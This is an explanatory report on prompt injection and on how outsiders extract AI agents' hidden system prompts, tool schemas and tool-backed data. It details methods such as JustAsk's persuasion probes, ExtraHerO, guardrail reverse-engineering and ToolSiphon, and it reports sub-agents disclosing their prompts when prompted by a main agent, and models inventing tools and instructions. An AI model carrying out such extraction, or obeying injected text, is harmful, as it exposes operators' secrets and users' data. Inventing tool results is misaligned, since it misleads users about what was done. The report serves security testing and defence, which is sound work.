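# Prompt injection in AI agents: how outsiders infer a hidden design and exploit it

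## What an agent hides, and why injected text can steer it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that the model follows as an instruction, even though it comes from a source with no authority to give one, such as a web page or a stranger's email. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, call tools such as a search engine or a mail client, and act on the results. An agent that follows injected text may send off a file or move money, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer.

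Companies that offer agents as a service usually hide the agent's instructions, its tools and the order of its steps. Outsiders can still infer parts of this design from the agent's behaviour, and an attacker who knows the design may be able to word and place an injection more effectively.

### One request, step by step

OpenAI (2025) included a complete request in its guide to "harmony", the input format of its open-weight gpt-oss models. In the example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. Two blocks of text that the user normally doesn't see precede the question. The system message gives the model's identity, the current date and the amount of reasoning to do. The developer message holds the developer's standing instructions, which most people call the system prompt. Here they are a single line asking for a friendly tone. Three tool schemas follow, each a few lines of text that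 give the model a tool's name, description and parameters. The tools look up the user's location, the weather in one place and the weather in several places.

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the context (everything the model receives as input), runs the tools, keeps the memory and starts any other agents. It also converts the text into tokens, the short fragments that a model reads and writes, and the model continues from the last token. In OpenAI's example, the model first writes in its reasoning that it needs the weather function, then writes a tool call with the function's name and "San Francisco" as the location. A special token after the call signals the harness to stop generating.

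So far the model has only written text. Ordinary code in the harness now runs the function and appends the result (sunny, 20 degrees) to the sequence. The harness then sends the whole sequence, from the identity line to the temperature, back to the model, which continues it with either another tool call or an answer.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes the same loop as a formula. At step t the context is Hₜ = (T, A₁…Aₜ₋₁, O₁…Oₜ₋₁), where T is the user's task, each A is an action of the model and each O is what the tools returned. The model, π, draws its next action from a distribution that depends on the entire context: Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ). The harness executes the tool calls in Aₜ and adds the results to form Hₜ₊₁. The loop ends when an action contains no tool call. An injection changes only Oₜ. If an attacker wrote part of Oₜ, that text becomes part of Hₜ₊₁, and the model chooses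 its next action based on it, even though the model, the system prompt and the code are unchanged.

### One sequence, many authors

Developers usually handle a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as "system" or "user". According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, the library turns this list into one sequence of tokens, often with control tokens to mark the roles. Anthropic's programming interface also puts tools into the prompt. It builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and any system prompt the developer supplied, according to the company's *Define tools*. Search results and web pages then join the same context, which *Silent Egress* (2026) calls a "flat context window".

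The role labels do have some effect on the model's behavior. The provider's software writes them, and developers train models to rank the roles. OpenAI's ranking for gpt-oss, from highest authority to lowest, is system, developer, user, assistant and tool, so the model should follow the user when a tool result conflicts with the user's instructions. But this ranking is a tendency the model learned in training. No mechanism checks whether the text that influences each new token has the authority to do so.

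Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how little a role label can affect the way a model represents text. They trained classifiers to identify the role of a text from a model's internal activations. The training data was the same web text under different role labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. In four open-weight models, the style of the text outweighed its new label. The classifiers still gave the text a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's, and at most a 20% probability of being a tool's.

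The same measurement predicted whether attacks worked. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file, using the same command in many framings. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) was 2% where the command registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most.

The classifier results come from models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. Models do not obey everything they read. In a separate test, a plain fake user command on a web page succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on every model except the smaller gpt-oss, where it succeeded in 26%. When the attackers added forged reasoning in the style of the model's own, success rose to between 56 and 70%. Ye and colleagues infer that models resist patterns they met in training and do not reliably track where text came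 from. If they are right, a low success rate for a familiar attack is weak evidence that an unfamiliar one will fail. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise classes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the user types the malicious text, while in an indirect injection, someone places it in content that the agent will read. For example, a recruiter might ask a screening tool to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. The hidden sentence reaches the model through the recruiter's ordinary request, so the applicant never has to use the tool.

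Direct prompt injection came first. In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI as "command injection", and someone on Twitter used the phrase "prompt-injection attack" the same month. The name caught on in September, after Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence, could follow instructions in the sentence instead. Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

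Leaks of hidden instructions began the same week, when users got a recruitment startup's Twitter bot to disclose its instructions. The bot replied to any mention of remote work, and it had been told to be positive about remote work and to speak as "we". In February 2023, a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to output its internal guidelines and its codename, "Sydney". These are early cases of extraction, the recovery of a hidden part of a system from its outputs.

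Also in February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept of indirect injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools. They described how an attacker can leave text where a search will find it, email it to an assistant that processes the inbox, or trick users into pasting it themselves. The last route shows that "direct" and "indirect" describe the channel through which the text arrives, since the person who enters it may be a victim.

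### Memory, sub-agents and what stays hidden

A working agent's context draws on many more sources than the two or three short messages needed for a weather question. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied 12 harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, and found that they loaded memory files, configuration, descriptions of installed skills (short instruction files for particular tasks), directory listings and even recent commit messages from a code repository. They describe each source by its content, its role and its scope, which may be one session, one project or all of a user's projects. Because the harness assigns the role, text can gain authority when it moves from one source to another. For example, a sentence that arrives as tool output and is saved to a memory file may return in later sessions with that file's authority. Li and colleagues reported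 282 context sources across the 12 harnesses that were vulnerable to text gaining authority or a wider scope in this way.

Tools that an agent calls in sequence share one context, so the output of one can influence the call to the next. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary programs that a script runs one after another, which cannot read each other's memory and exchange only what the script passes along.

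A multi-agent system, in which agents with separate roles pass work to one another, has partitions of a sort. In the harnesses that Li and colleagues studied, a sub-agent starts with a fresh context and its own system prompt. A research service, for example, might have four agents: a coordinator that divides up the question, a searcher that reads the web, a writer that drafts a report, and a checker that returns the draft to the writer until it passes. The system's topology is the graph of which agent passes output to which. Its control flow is the order of the steps and the conditions that decide each one, such as a rule that the checker may return a draft only twice.

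An injection on a web page enters only the searcher's context. To change the report, it must survive the searcher's summary, affect the writer and get past the checker. An injection is multi-step if its effect has to pass through several steps or agents before it does harm. Knowing what those steps and agents are and how they connect helps an attacker design one.

A customer of the research service sees a question box and a finished report. The service normally hides the agents' system prompts, the tool schemas, the number of agents, the topology and the control flow. It should also hide the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises developers against showing it to end users, partly because it can reveal rules from the developers' instructions.

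Secrecy varies by product, though. Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic published most of the system prompts for its chat models, while the prompts for their tools became known through a leak. An operator who builds on an open-source harness has private prompts but a largely public control loop.

### Three positions outside the system

What an outsider can learn and do depends on where that person stands.

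| Outsider | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| User of the public interface | Answers, their timing, and any citations or progress notes on display | The user's messages and uploaded files |
| Author of content that the agent reads | Usually nothing | Part of a tool result, such as a web page, an email or a bug report |
| Supplier of a tool | The calls that reach the tool, with their arguments | The tool's name, description and schema, and whatever it returns |

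The user is best placed to learn about an agent's hidden design, because they can send probes, which are inputs meant to reveal information about the system rather than get work done, and can repeat and vary them at will. Some products also disclose information without being probed. For example, OpenAI's format lets a model write a "preamble" telling the user which tools it is about to call. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, assume that an attacker can often learn a workflow's general purpose and its tools' fields from documentation or from the application's behaviour.

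An attacker who only writes content for the agent to read has less information. The "realistic attacker" of He and colleagues does not know the agent's architecture, its defences or the user's task, and cannot watch the session, so the attacker has to write text that might work on many agents and many tasks. Some of the attacker's goals need a tool that the user's task does not, as when a request to summarise email ends in a money transfer. Others only need different arguments for a tool the agent was going to use anyway, as when an agent that summarises and publishes articles publishes the attacker's content. He and colleagues consider the second case harder to defend against, since taking tools away from the agent does not help.

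The supplier of a tool can get text into an agent's context most easily. In the harnesses that Li and colleagues describe, the name and short description of every installed skill enter the context at the start, and the full instructions follow if the agent invokes the skill. A supplier may therefore influence an agent that never uses its skill. Dong and colleagues consider an attacker who can define a tool or rewrite its schema stronger than one who can only write content.

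One person can be in more than one of these positions. If anyone can open an account, an attacker can probe the service as a customer and then use what they learn in a web page aimed at other customers. Testing the chat window and the documents separately would miss this combined attack.

Security researchers also grade attackers by what they know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, whose current edition is by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). According to SC Media's summary, an earlier edition sorted attacks into white-box, grey-box and black-box. For an agent, white-box access means seeing the code, the prompts, the logs and perhaps the model's weights. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, but not the code, weights, logs or internal messages. Grey-box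 access is anything in between, such as knowing which harness a service runs on but not its prompts. A user has black-box access, and the author of a web page has less because they see no outputs.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A program is vulnerable if it builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, because a visitor who types the right punctuation can end the data field early and add commands.

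Prompt injection also resembles SQL injection in how attackers prepare. In "blind" SQL injection, the attacker can't see the database's replies, so they add a true condition to a page request and then a false one. If the page loads normally in one case and comes up blank in the other, the condition is reaching the database, and further yes-or-no conditions can reveal the software version and then the contents. Attackers probing an agent also use small differences in visible behaviour to learn its hidden structure before exploiting it.

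The remedy for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database cannot interpret that input as a command, whatever it contains. In 2022, Willison hoped for a language model that would separate instructions from input in the same way. One GPT-3 model already had separate fields for the two, but injections in the input field still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought such a separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

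In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that injected text can steer an agent because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The article calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning programs that an attacker can trick into using privileges the attacker lacks. It warns that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and advises developers to limit the damage instead. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that in June 2026 the security researcher Ariel Fogel still described the problem as unsolved.

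*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem, with the caveat "if attainable". Some designs already handle the separation in ordinary code rather than in the model. The paper also says that separation would not be enough, because false data can still corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no injected instructions.

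Agents also raise a difficulty that databases do not, because users often want what an agent reads to change what it does. A visitor's name, by contrast, should never change the structure of a database query. He et al. give the example of a user who asks an agent to read a web page and write to Alice if the page is in English, and otherwise to Bob. A user may even ask the agent to complete the to-do list in a file, in which case the data consists of instructions.

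Probing a language model is less reliable than probing a database, which normally gives the same reply to the same test. A model's output varies from run to run, and a model asked for its instructions may produce plausible ones that nobody wrote. A tester who seems to have extracted a system prompt therefore has to compare it with the real one to know whether the extraction succeeded.

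## Testing whether the hidden instructions can be recovered

An outsider can try to recover an agent's hidden instructions by asking for them in a way the agent does not refuse, or by inferring the rules from what the agent will and will not do. Asking may produce the developer's exact words, or fluent text that the agent made up. Observing the agent never reveals the wording, but it does provide evidence of how the agent actually behaves.

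### Asking for the text

Asking a model for its system prompt can work because the prompt and the question are in the same context, and a model that can follow its instructions can usually repeat them. Developers therefore tell or train their models to refuse, and attackers change the form of the request. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) separates explicit attempts, which name the prompt, from implicit ones, which would reveal it as a side effect of another task, such as completing or repeating a text.

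Several methods from 2024 automate attempts to recover hidden instructions. PLeak optimises its requests on a substitute model that the attacker controls, then sends them to the target. Raccoon replays a catalogue of handwritten requests. A third method, output2prompt, trains a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the target's answers to a fixed set of questions.

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why system prompts are harder to extract from agents than from chatbots. Agents' prompts are long and structured, and can exceed 4,000 tokens in commercial products. Users also often see only a final answer or a click on a screen instead of everything the model wrote. When the researchers hid the model's reasoning and tool calls, an older attack recovered less of the prompt.

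ExtraHerO, the method developed by Li, Lin and colleagues, starts from a template of the parts a system prompt usually has. It asks about one part at a time, compares each answer with the template, and aims the next question at what is missing. It stops when the answers add few new words. If the answers keep adding new words without filling any gaps, it starts again, because the researchers take this as a sign that the model is making things up.

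They also tested six agents that operate a phone, a browser or a PC. The request appeared as visible text on a web page, and the agent typed its reply. This let the page's author, who usually sees no output, read the reply.

### Inferring the rules from refusals

Suppose a shop's assistant grants small refunds itself and passes larger ones to a person. A customer asks about a refund of £50, then about £75 or £25 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so seven questions can find a limit between £1 and £100. Blind SQL injection works the same way, but a model's answers vary, so the customer has to repeat each question. The customer also doesn't learn whether the limit comes from a line in the system prompt, a check in the refund tool's code or a tendency of the model.

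Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, automated this approach for the safety rules of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They trained a small open model to imitate each service, using the service's scores of the model's answers as the reward. They drew new test requests from the cases where the model and the service differed most. The queries cost less than $85.

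Yao and colleagues report that the copies matched the services' rules at a rate above 0.92, but they measured this with a multiple-choice test of ethical values, not by comparing the copies with the companies' actual rules. They also tested jailbreak requests, which try to get a model to break its safety rules. One toxicity classifier scored ChatGPT's responses at 0.025, the copy's at 0.201 and the best rival method's at 0.254. So the copy had learned some of the behaviour but was far more permissive than the original.

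A refusal also doesn't show which part of the system produced it. The model may have learned it in training, the system prompt may require it, or a separate filter may have produced it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how many of the refusals credited to a filter actually come from it. For filters that the researchers ran themselves, it could distinguish one that never received an image from one that received it and did nothing. It doesn't claim to do this for a third-party filter that an operator cannot inspect.

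### How JustAsk chooses its probes

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), presented in January and revised in June, makes the boldest claim for recovering hidden instructions by asking for them. Its system, JustAsk, uses a coding agent to do the probing. The researchers gave the agent 28 kinds of probe, 14 of which take a single message. Six of these change the form of the request, for example by asking for a translation or a particular file format. The other eight use persuasion, such as flattery or a claim of authority. The 14 multi-message kinds spread the request over a conversation, for instance by starting with a small question and working up to a large one. The set of probes is fixed, and JustAsk learns only which kinds to use on which target.

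It chooses by the upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard method for dividing attempts among options of unknown value. Each kind of probe s gets a score:

UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c · √(ln N / nₛ)

Here r̄ₛ is the share of attempts using s that succeeded, nₛ is the number of those attempts, and N is the total number of attempts across all kinds of probe. The constant c, which JustAsk sets to √2, weights the second term. The first term favours probes that have worked, and the second favours probes that JustAsk has seldom tried. JustAsk chooses the probe with the highest score.

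Suppose JustAsk has made ten attempts with three kinds of probe. A succeeded in four of six attempts, B in one of three, and C failed in its only attempt. A scores 0.67 + 1.41 × √(2.30/6), or 1.54. B scores 1.57 and C scores 2.15. JustAsk therefore tries C next, even though it has never worked, because one failure is little evidence.

Zheng and colleagues allowed 20 attempts per model. The rule had little chance to help in their main test, because 85% of the models counted as successes on the first attempt, before there were any results to learn from. It mattered more in a smaller test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt. JustAsk's best similarity to that prompt, out of a maximum of 1, rose from 0.756 with three attempts to 0.889 with ten, while random choice rose from 0.713 to 0.867. A plain request scored about 0.80 however often the agent repeated it, so it beat JustAsk at three attempts.

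### Claude Code and the 41 models

The project began with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which then ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Zheng and colleagues asked the main agent for its system prompt, and it complied. Its sub-agents refused at first, but disclosed their prompts after the researchers told the main agent to use extraction strategies on them. (An outsider who can reach only the first agent in a chain needs other methods.)

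The five recovered texts total 6,973 tokens and range from 439 for the sub-agent that explores files to 2,181 for the general-purpose one. They include each agent's limits. For example, the exploring agent may only read files, and the agent that runs shell commands has detailed rules against destructive changes to a code repository.

Zheng and colleagues then ran JustAsk on 41 commercially available models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one programming interface. They report success on all 41. By their count, 33 models disclosed their instructions after a single request to reflect on them, and the other 8 did so after several messages.

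### What 100% success measured

Success in this test meant that a model's answers agreed with each other. JustAsk turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measured agreement as the cosine of the angle between embeddings. It averaged the agreement between repeats of one probe with the agreement between different probes, and counted an average of at least 0.7 as success. All 41 models passed, and the lowest score was 0.715. A threshold of 0.80 would have reduced the success rate to 73.2%, and a threshold of 0.85 would have reduced it to 46.3%. The records are unclear because the full results list both kinds of agreement for all 41 models, but their caption says the researchers recorded agreement between repeats for 2 models and agreement between different probes for 32.

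Agreement between answers shows that a model's description of itself is stable. The description may still come from training rather than a hidden prompt, because companies train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and a model can repeat this in reply to almost any question about itself. *Just Ask* gives two answers of this sort, with a similarity of 0.891, as its worked example of a successful extraction. Zheng and colleagues class 68% of the extractions as weak, meaning they gave a basic identity and generic guidelines. Another 29% had detailed rules. Only Grok, xAI's model, gave actual prompt text.

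Most of the 41 models probably had no developer's prompt to reveal, and Zheng and colleagues did not check whether they did. They reached the models through a programming interface, where the customer normally supplies the system prompt, and 29 of the 41 were open-weight models or community fine-tunes, which a host can run without one. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that updates to the prompt in the company's apps do not apply to the programming interface. Claude Opus 4.5 may therefore have been right when it denied having a verbatim document to share, but JustAsk counted the attempt as a success, with a score of 0.874.

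Some bare interfaces add hidden text. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's interface and got the right answer, which the model could only have taken from its context. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted a short text that also set the length of answers to 3 out of 10. Willison could not confirm the wording, but when he asked GPT-5 about the setting by name, without giving the value, it answered "about 3/10". Developers complained about the inserted message in *TO OPENAI*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

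That text was only a few lines about the date, the length of answers and the output format. The text JustAsk obtained from the later GPT-5.2-codex looks quite different, with principles, priorities, constraints and refusal templates. In the final messages of that 11-message conversation, JustAsk had asked for a template presented as fiction, so the model may simply have written one.

The models' mistakes about who developed them are further evidence that many of these answers came from training. Eleven of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of them never named the right one. StepFun's Step3 named DeepSeek, OpenAI or StepFun, depending on the probe. Zheng and colleagues blame the errors on training data that contained other models' output. All 11 extractions count towards the 100%, but at least the wrong developer names in them probably did not come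 from a developer's instructions, because a company is very unlikely to write a system prompt that credits a competitor.

### Identifying the model without asking it

A tester who wants to know which model runs an agent should look at how it writes rather than what it claims to be. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports that LLMmap, an early tool for this, told 42 models apart with eight queries. LLMmap relied on unusual inputs, whereas White and colleagues used ordinary conversation.

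Researchers had one model hold conversations with agents built from six base models and 40 system prompts, producing 240,000 transcripts on subjects such as customer support and negotiation. A classifier that used word and character frequencies, punctuation and reply length identified the base model with 98% accuracy. It even distinguished the two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss with 95% accuracy. But it could choose only among the six models it was trained on, so it would mislabel a service running any other model.

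A related problem is telling whether one model derives from another. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) alters each query slightly and compares how the two models' answers change. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that derivation is still hard to establish reliably from black-box access alone.

System prompts are harder to identify from conversations than models are. White and colleagues' classifier chose correctly between two known prompts 91% of the time on average, but less than 80% of the time when one prompt was a paraphrase of the other. For prompts absent from the training data, the researchers trained a second system to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random matching pair above a random non-matching one. Guessing scores 0.5. The system scored 0.77 with one pair of conversations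 and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent. On five airlines' chatbots, with names and destinations disguised, it scored 0.87 and 0.93.

A tester can use this method to detect whether the operator has changed the model or the prompt between two sessions, which would make their results not comparable. The method doesn't reveal what the prompt contains.

### Comparing extractions with real prompts

In several tests of JustAsk, Zheng and colleagues could compare the extracted prompt with the real one. These tests are better evidence for the method than its headline figure.

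| Target | Source of the real prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's exploring sub-agent | The software package that users install | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI's published prompts | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | Its open source code | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent | Its open source code | 0.67 |
| Four models with a prompt of 1,168 tokens | The researchers | 0.73 to 0.81 |

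The Claude Code result is the most convincing, because the extracted prompt and the text in the package contain the same read-only restrictions in similar words. It shows that asking can recover much of a real prompt. But the first four prompts in the table were already publicly available, and their developers may have put little effort into guarding them. Three closed products (Cursor's command-line agent, Perplexity Sonar and Copilot CLI) would be a better test. They scored between 0.62 and 0.68, but *Just Ask* does not identify the real prompts used for those scores.

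The test with the 1,168-token prompt also compared JustAsk with older methods, giving each method three attempts. Raccoon's fixed catalogue did much better on DeepSeek V3 (0.950 against 0.752) and Gemini Flash (0.941 against 0.812). JustAsk did slightly better on GPT-4o, the most resistant of the four models.

Zheng and colleagues defend their use of agreement between answers by citing cases where they knew the real prompt. In those cases, agreement had a correlation of 0.94 with the answers' similarity to the prompt. Agreement may therefore be a good sign of accuracy when a prompt exists, but it cannot establish that there is one.

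### Similar text with different rules

A recovered prompt can score as highly similar to the real one and still mean the opposite. Li, Lin and colleagues give the example of an instruction that tells an agent to access a user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. On BERTScore, a common measure of similarity, a version that told the agent to refuse all three tasks scored 96.72 out of 100, while a version that kept the meaning but changed the wording and layout scored 86.53.

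They therefore also measured what share of a prompt's key terms, such as its constraints and operations, appeared in the extraction. The two measures can differ widely. ExtraHerO's extraction from MobileAgent, which operates a phone, had a similarity of 82 and contained 77% of the key terms. Its extraction from SeeAct, which operates a browser, had a similarity of 78 but contained only 4% of the key terms.

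Counting key terms also has a weakness, because it doesn't penalise additions. One test prompt described an inventory bot with three functions and a rule to check expected demand when stock fell below ten units. ExtraHerO recovered all of this and scored 100%, even though it also added duties that weren't in the real prompt, including regulatory compliance and supplier reliability.

The choice of measure affects how well a defence appears to work. Zheng and colleagues tested two defences on four models from late 2025. Without a defence, the average similarity between the extracted prompt and the real one was 0.719. A one-sentence request not to share the configuration lowered the average by 6.0%, to 0.676, though similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A longer instruction that described the kinds of attack and told the model how to respond lowered the average to 0.587, which is 18.4%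 below the level without a defence.

These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers based the "real" prompts on what the models had said about themselves in the earlier test. A model could score well by describing itself as usual, without leaking anything, and *Just Ask* reports no baseline run without a prompt to show how high that score would be. Zheng and colleagues first planned to hide secrets such as keys in the prompts, but dropped the idea partly because the secrets "proved impractical to extract", even though they would have been the only part a model could not have guessed.

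Li, Lin and colleagues tested a plain prohibition on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. ExtraHerO's similarity score fell by only 11%, from 81.4 to 72.6, but the share of key terms it recovered fell by 71%, from 49.9% to 14.6%. A prohibition may therefore protect the specific rules much better than one would infer from the 6.0% figure. However, the researchers had not adapted their attack to the defence, as a determined attacker would. Adaptive attackers are also a problem for filters that score each incoming message for signs of extraction. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* found these filters effective against naive attacks made in a single message, but limited against attackers who adapt over several messages.

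A tester who works with the owner's permission can avoid most of these problems. The owner can supply the real prompt and put a random string in a test copy of it. If the string appears in the output, the leak is genuine. The tester can then send the same probes to the same model without the prompt, and disregard any output that appears in both cases. Finally, the tester can mark each rule in the prompt as recovered, missing or reversed, and separately list any rules in the output that aren't in the prompt.

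### Whether system prompts should be secret

The first argument for protecting system prompts is that they are commercially valuable. Li, Lin and colleagues call them key intellectual property, since a competitor who extracts one can copy much of a service's behaviour at almost no cost. The second argument is that a leaked prompt reveals rules an attacker can use. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers more freely in an educational context. An attacker who knows about this exception will claim that the context is educational.

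The opposing view is that security should not depend on keeping the prompt secret. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included system prompt leakage in its 2025 list for language-model applications. It advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or as a security control, and to keep passwords and keys out of it. Zheng and colleagues likewise advise defenders to treat prompts as effectively public. Their 100% figure doesn't prove that every prompt will leak, but the advice still holds because a company cannot undo even one successful extraction.

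Some companies publish prompts themselves. Anthropic publishes only one version of its core app prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. xAI keeps prompts for Grok in a public repository, on a GitHub page now named SpaceXAI. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," and argued that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. But published records can be incomplete. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt containing a line that Willison could not find in the published history. A tester who checks a recovered prompt against a published one should first confirm that the published one is in use.

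Developers who build on someone else's model have their own reason to want its hidden instructions disclosed. The hidden text in GPT-5's interface appeared to take precedence over developers' instructions, and Willison wanted to know everything the model received along with his own instructions.

The commercial argument and OWASP's advice are compatible, because a company can keep its prompt private to slow down imitators and still design the agent as if every attacker had read it. A customer who discovers the refund limit of the shop's assistant gains little if the payment code enforces it, but if the limit exists only in the prompt, the customer knows which instruction to attack.

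## Testing whether the tools and the data behind them can be mapped

An outsider can learn what an agent is supposed to do from a recovered system prompt, and what it can do from an inventory of its tools. Suppose the shop's assistant has three tools. One finds orders from an email address, one issues a refund for an order number and an amount, and one searches the help pages. An inventory lists these actions, the arguments each one needs, and which outputs can be used as inputs to other tools. The lookup tool returns the order number that the refund tool needs, so anyone who can get the assistant to look up a stranger's orders can obtain one of the two arguments for a refund. Links like this help an attacker plan a multi-step injection.

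Outsiders can learn about tools from the agent's descriptions of them, its error messages, details in its ordinary answers and its behaviour on websites. They may also want the data behind a tool, which is sometimes worth more than the tool's name and schema.

### Asking for the list, and why agents invent tools

A model can often repeat its tool schemas on request, as it can its system prompt, but it can also make them up. Tool names follow conventions, so a model trained on thousands of them can easily guess that a weather agent has a function called something like "get_weather" that takes a city as its argument. MASLeak, an extraction attack on multi-agent systems, had weaker results on tools.

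Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, measured how often models act as if a missing tool existed. They wrote questions that a model could answer only with a particular tool, such as a request for the current time in a named place, and gave the model no tools. A model failed if, for example, it invented both a clock function and its output. In a second test, they gave the model one irrelevant tool.

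| Model | Failures with no tools | Failures with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| A model of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

Training a model to reason before it used tools made the problem worse. Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate when no tools were available rose from 34.8% to 90.2% after this training, but only to 41.4% after the same training without the reasoning step. These are small open models, and the rates overstate how often they made things up, because the judge also counted direct answers as failures. Still, the results show why a tester shouldn't accept a plausible tool result as proof that the tool exists.

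Errors and follow-up questions can be better evidence than a model's list of its tools. If a tool call fails because a field is missing, the tool's code returns an error to the model, which may tell the user the field's name. If an assistant asks for an order number before it will discuss a refund, the order number is probably an argument to one of its tools. But a model can write a convincing error message without calling a tool, so a tester has to confirm these findings too.

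The owner's logs show conclusively which tool calls the harness ran. If the logs aren't available, the tester needs evidence that the model could not have produced without calling the tool. The random-string test for system prompts also works for a search tool if the owner puts the string in a test document. For a refund tool, the tester can check whether a test account's balance changes.

### Rebuilding the documents behind a tool

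*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) introduced ToolSiphon, an attack that tries to copy the source behind a knowledge tool, such as the research reports behind a stock-analysis service, by asking ordinary questions. The attacker is a customer who sees only final answers but already knows roughly what the tool does, perhaps from the service's advertising. ToolSiphon therefore maps the data behind a tool but doesn't discover the tool itself.

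The agent can make mapping harder by choosing a different tool or by shortening the question when it writes the tool's arguments. For example, it may reduce a detailed account of someone's symptoms to the search term "headache", so many different questions return the same records.

To get the agent to choose the target tool, ToolSiphon looks for phrases that fit the target's description and no other tool's. Each phrase c gets a score:

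m(c) = α(c) − β(c)

Here α is the phrase's similarity to the target's description, and β is its highest similarity to any phrase from a related tool's description. Suppose a medical agent has one tool for past consultations and another for clinical guidelines. "Treatment of symptoms" might score 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, because it fits both tools, while "what doctors told earlier patients" might score 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. ToolSiphon builds its questions around the five phrases with the highest scores. If the attacker has no descriptions of the other tools, a language model generates five plausible ones for comparison.

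To cover the source, ToolSiphon collects names, identifiers and field values from each answer and puts a few of them, unchanged, into the next question. The agent is more likely to keep specific terms than long descriptions when it shortens text. For example, an answer about urinary pain may mention interstitial cystitis, and a question about that condition may reach new records. ToolSiphon tracks what share of the details in each answer is new and moves to another part of the source when that share falls.

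Zang and colleagues tested this on an agent running Gemini 3 Flash with ten tools, two of which overlapped with the target. They used six sources of 200 records each and allowed 200 questions per source. ToolSiphon recovered 74.3% of the records with descriptions of the other tools and 66.3% without them, compared with 47.0% and 42.2% for the best older method. On three of the sources, they also tested the effects of choosing phrases and reusing details that the agent disclosed in ordinary answers. Recovery was 16.7% with neither technique, 29.0% with phrase choice alone and 68.7% with both. Reusing details accounted for most of the improvement, raising recovery to 56.7% on its own.

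A record counted as recovered if another model judged that the copy kept its core information, so the copies were not always word for word. The test also allowed a generous one question per record. With the same 200 questions, ToolSiphon's coverage held up for sources of 500 records but fell at 700 and 1,000.

Ordinary use also exposes data. On the health source, 200 medical exam questions from a public dataset reached 41% of the records and 1,000 reached 53%, while ToolSiphon's 200 reached 82%. But the text obtained through ordinary questions was much less faithful to the originals than ToolSiphon's.

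ToolSiphon performed worse when two tools did the same job with different data. Its combined score for coverage and accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.31 when one of the two related tools was functionally identical to the target, and to 0.13 when both were. An attacker who only wants to imitate the service could keep all the records, whichever tool they came from.

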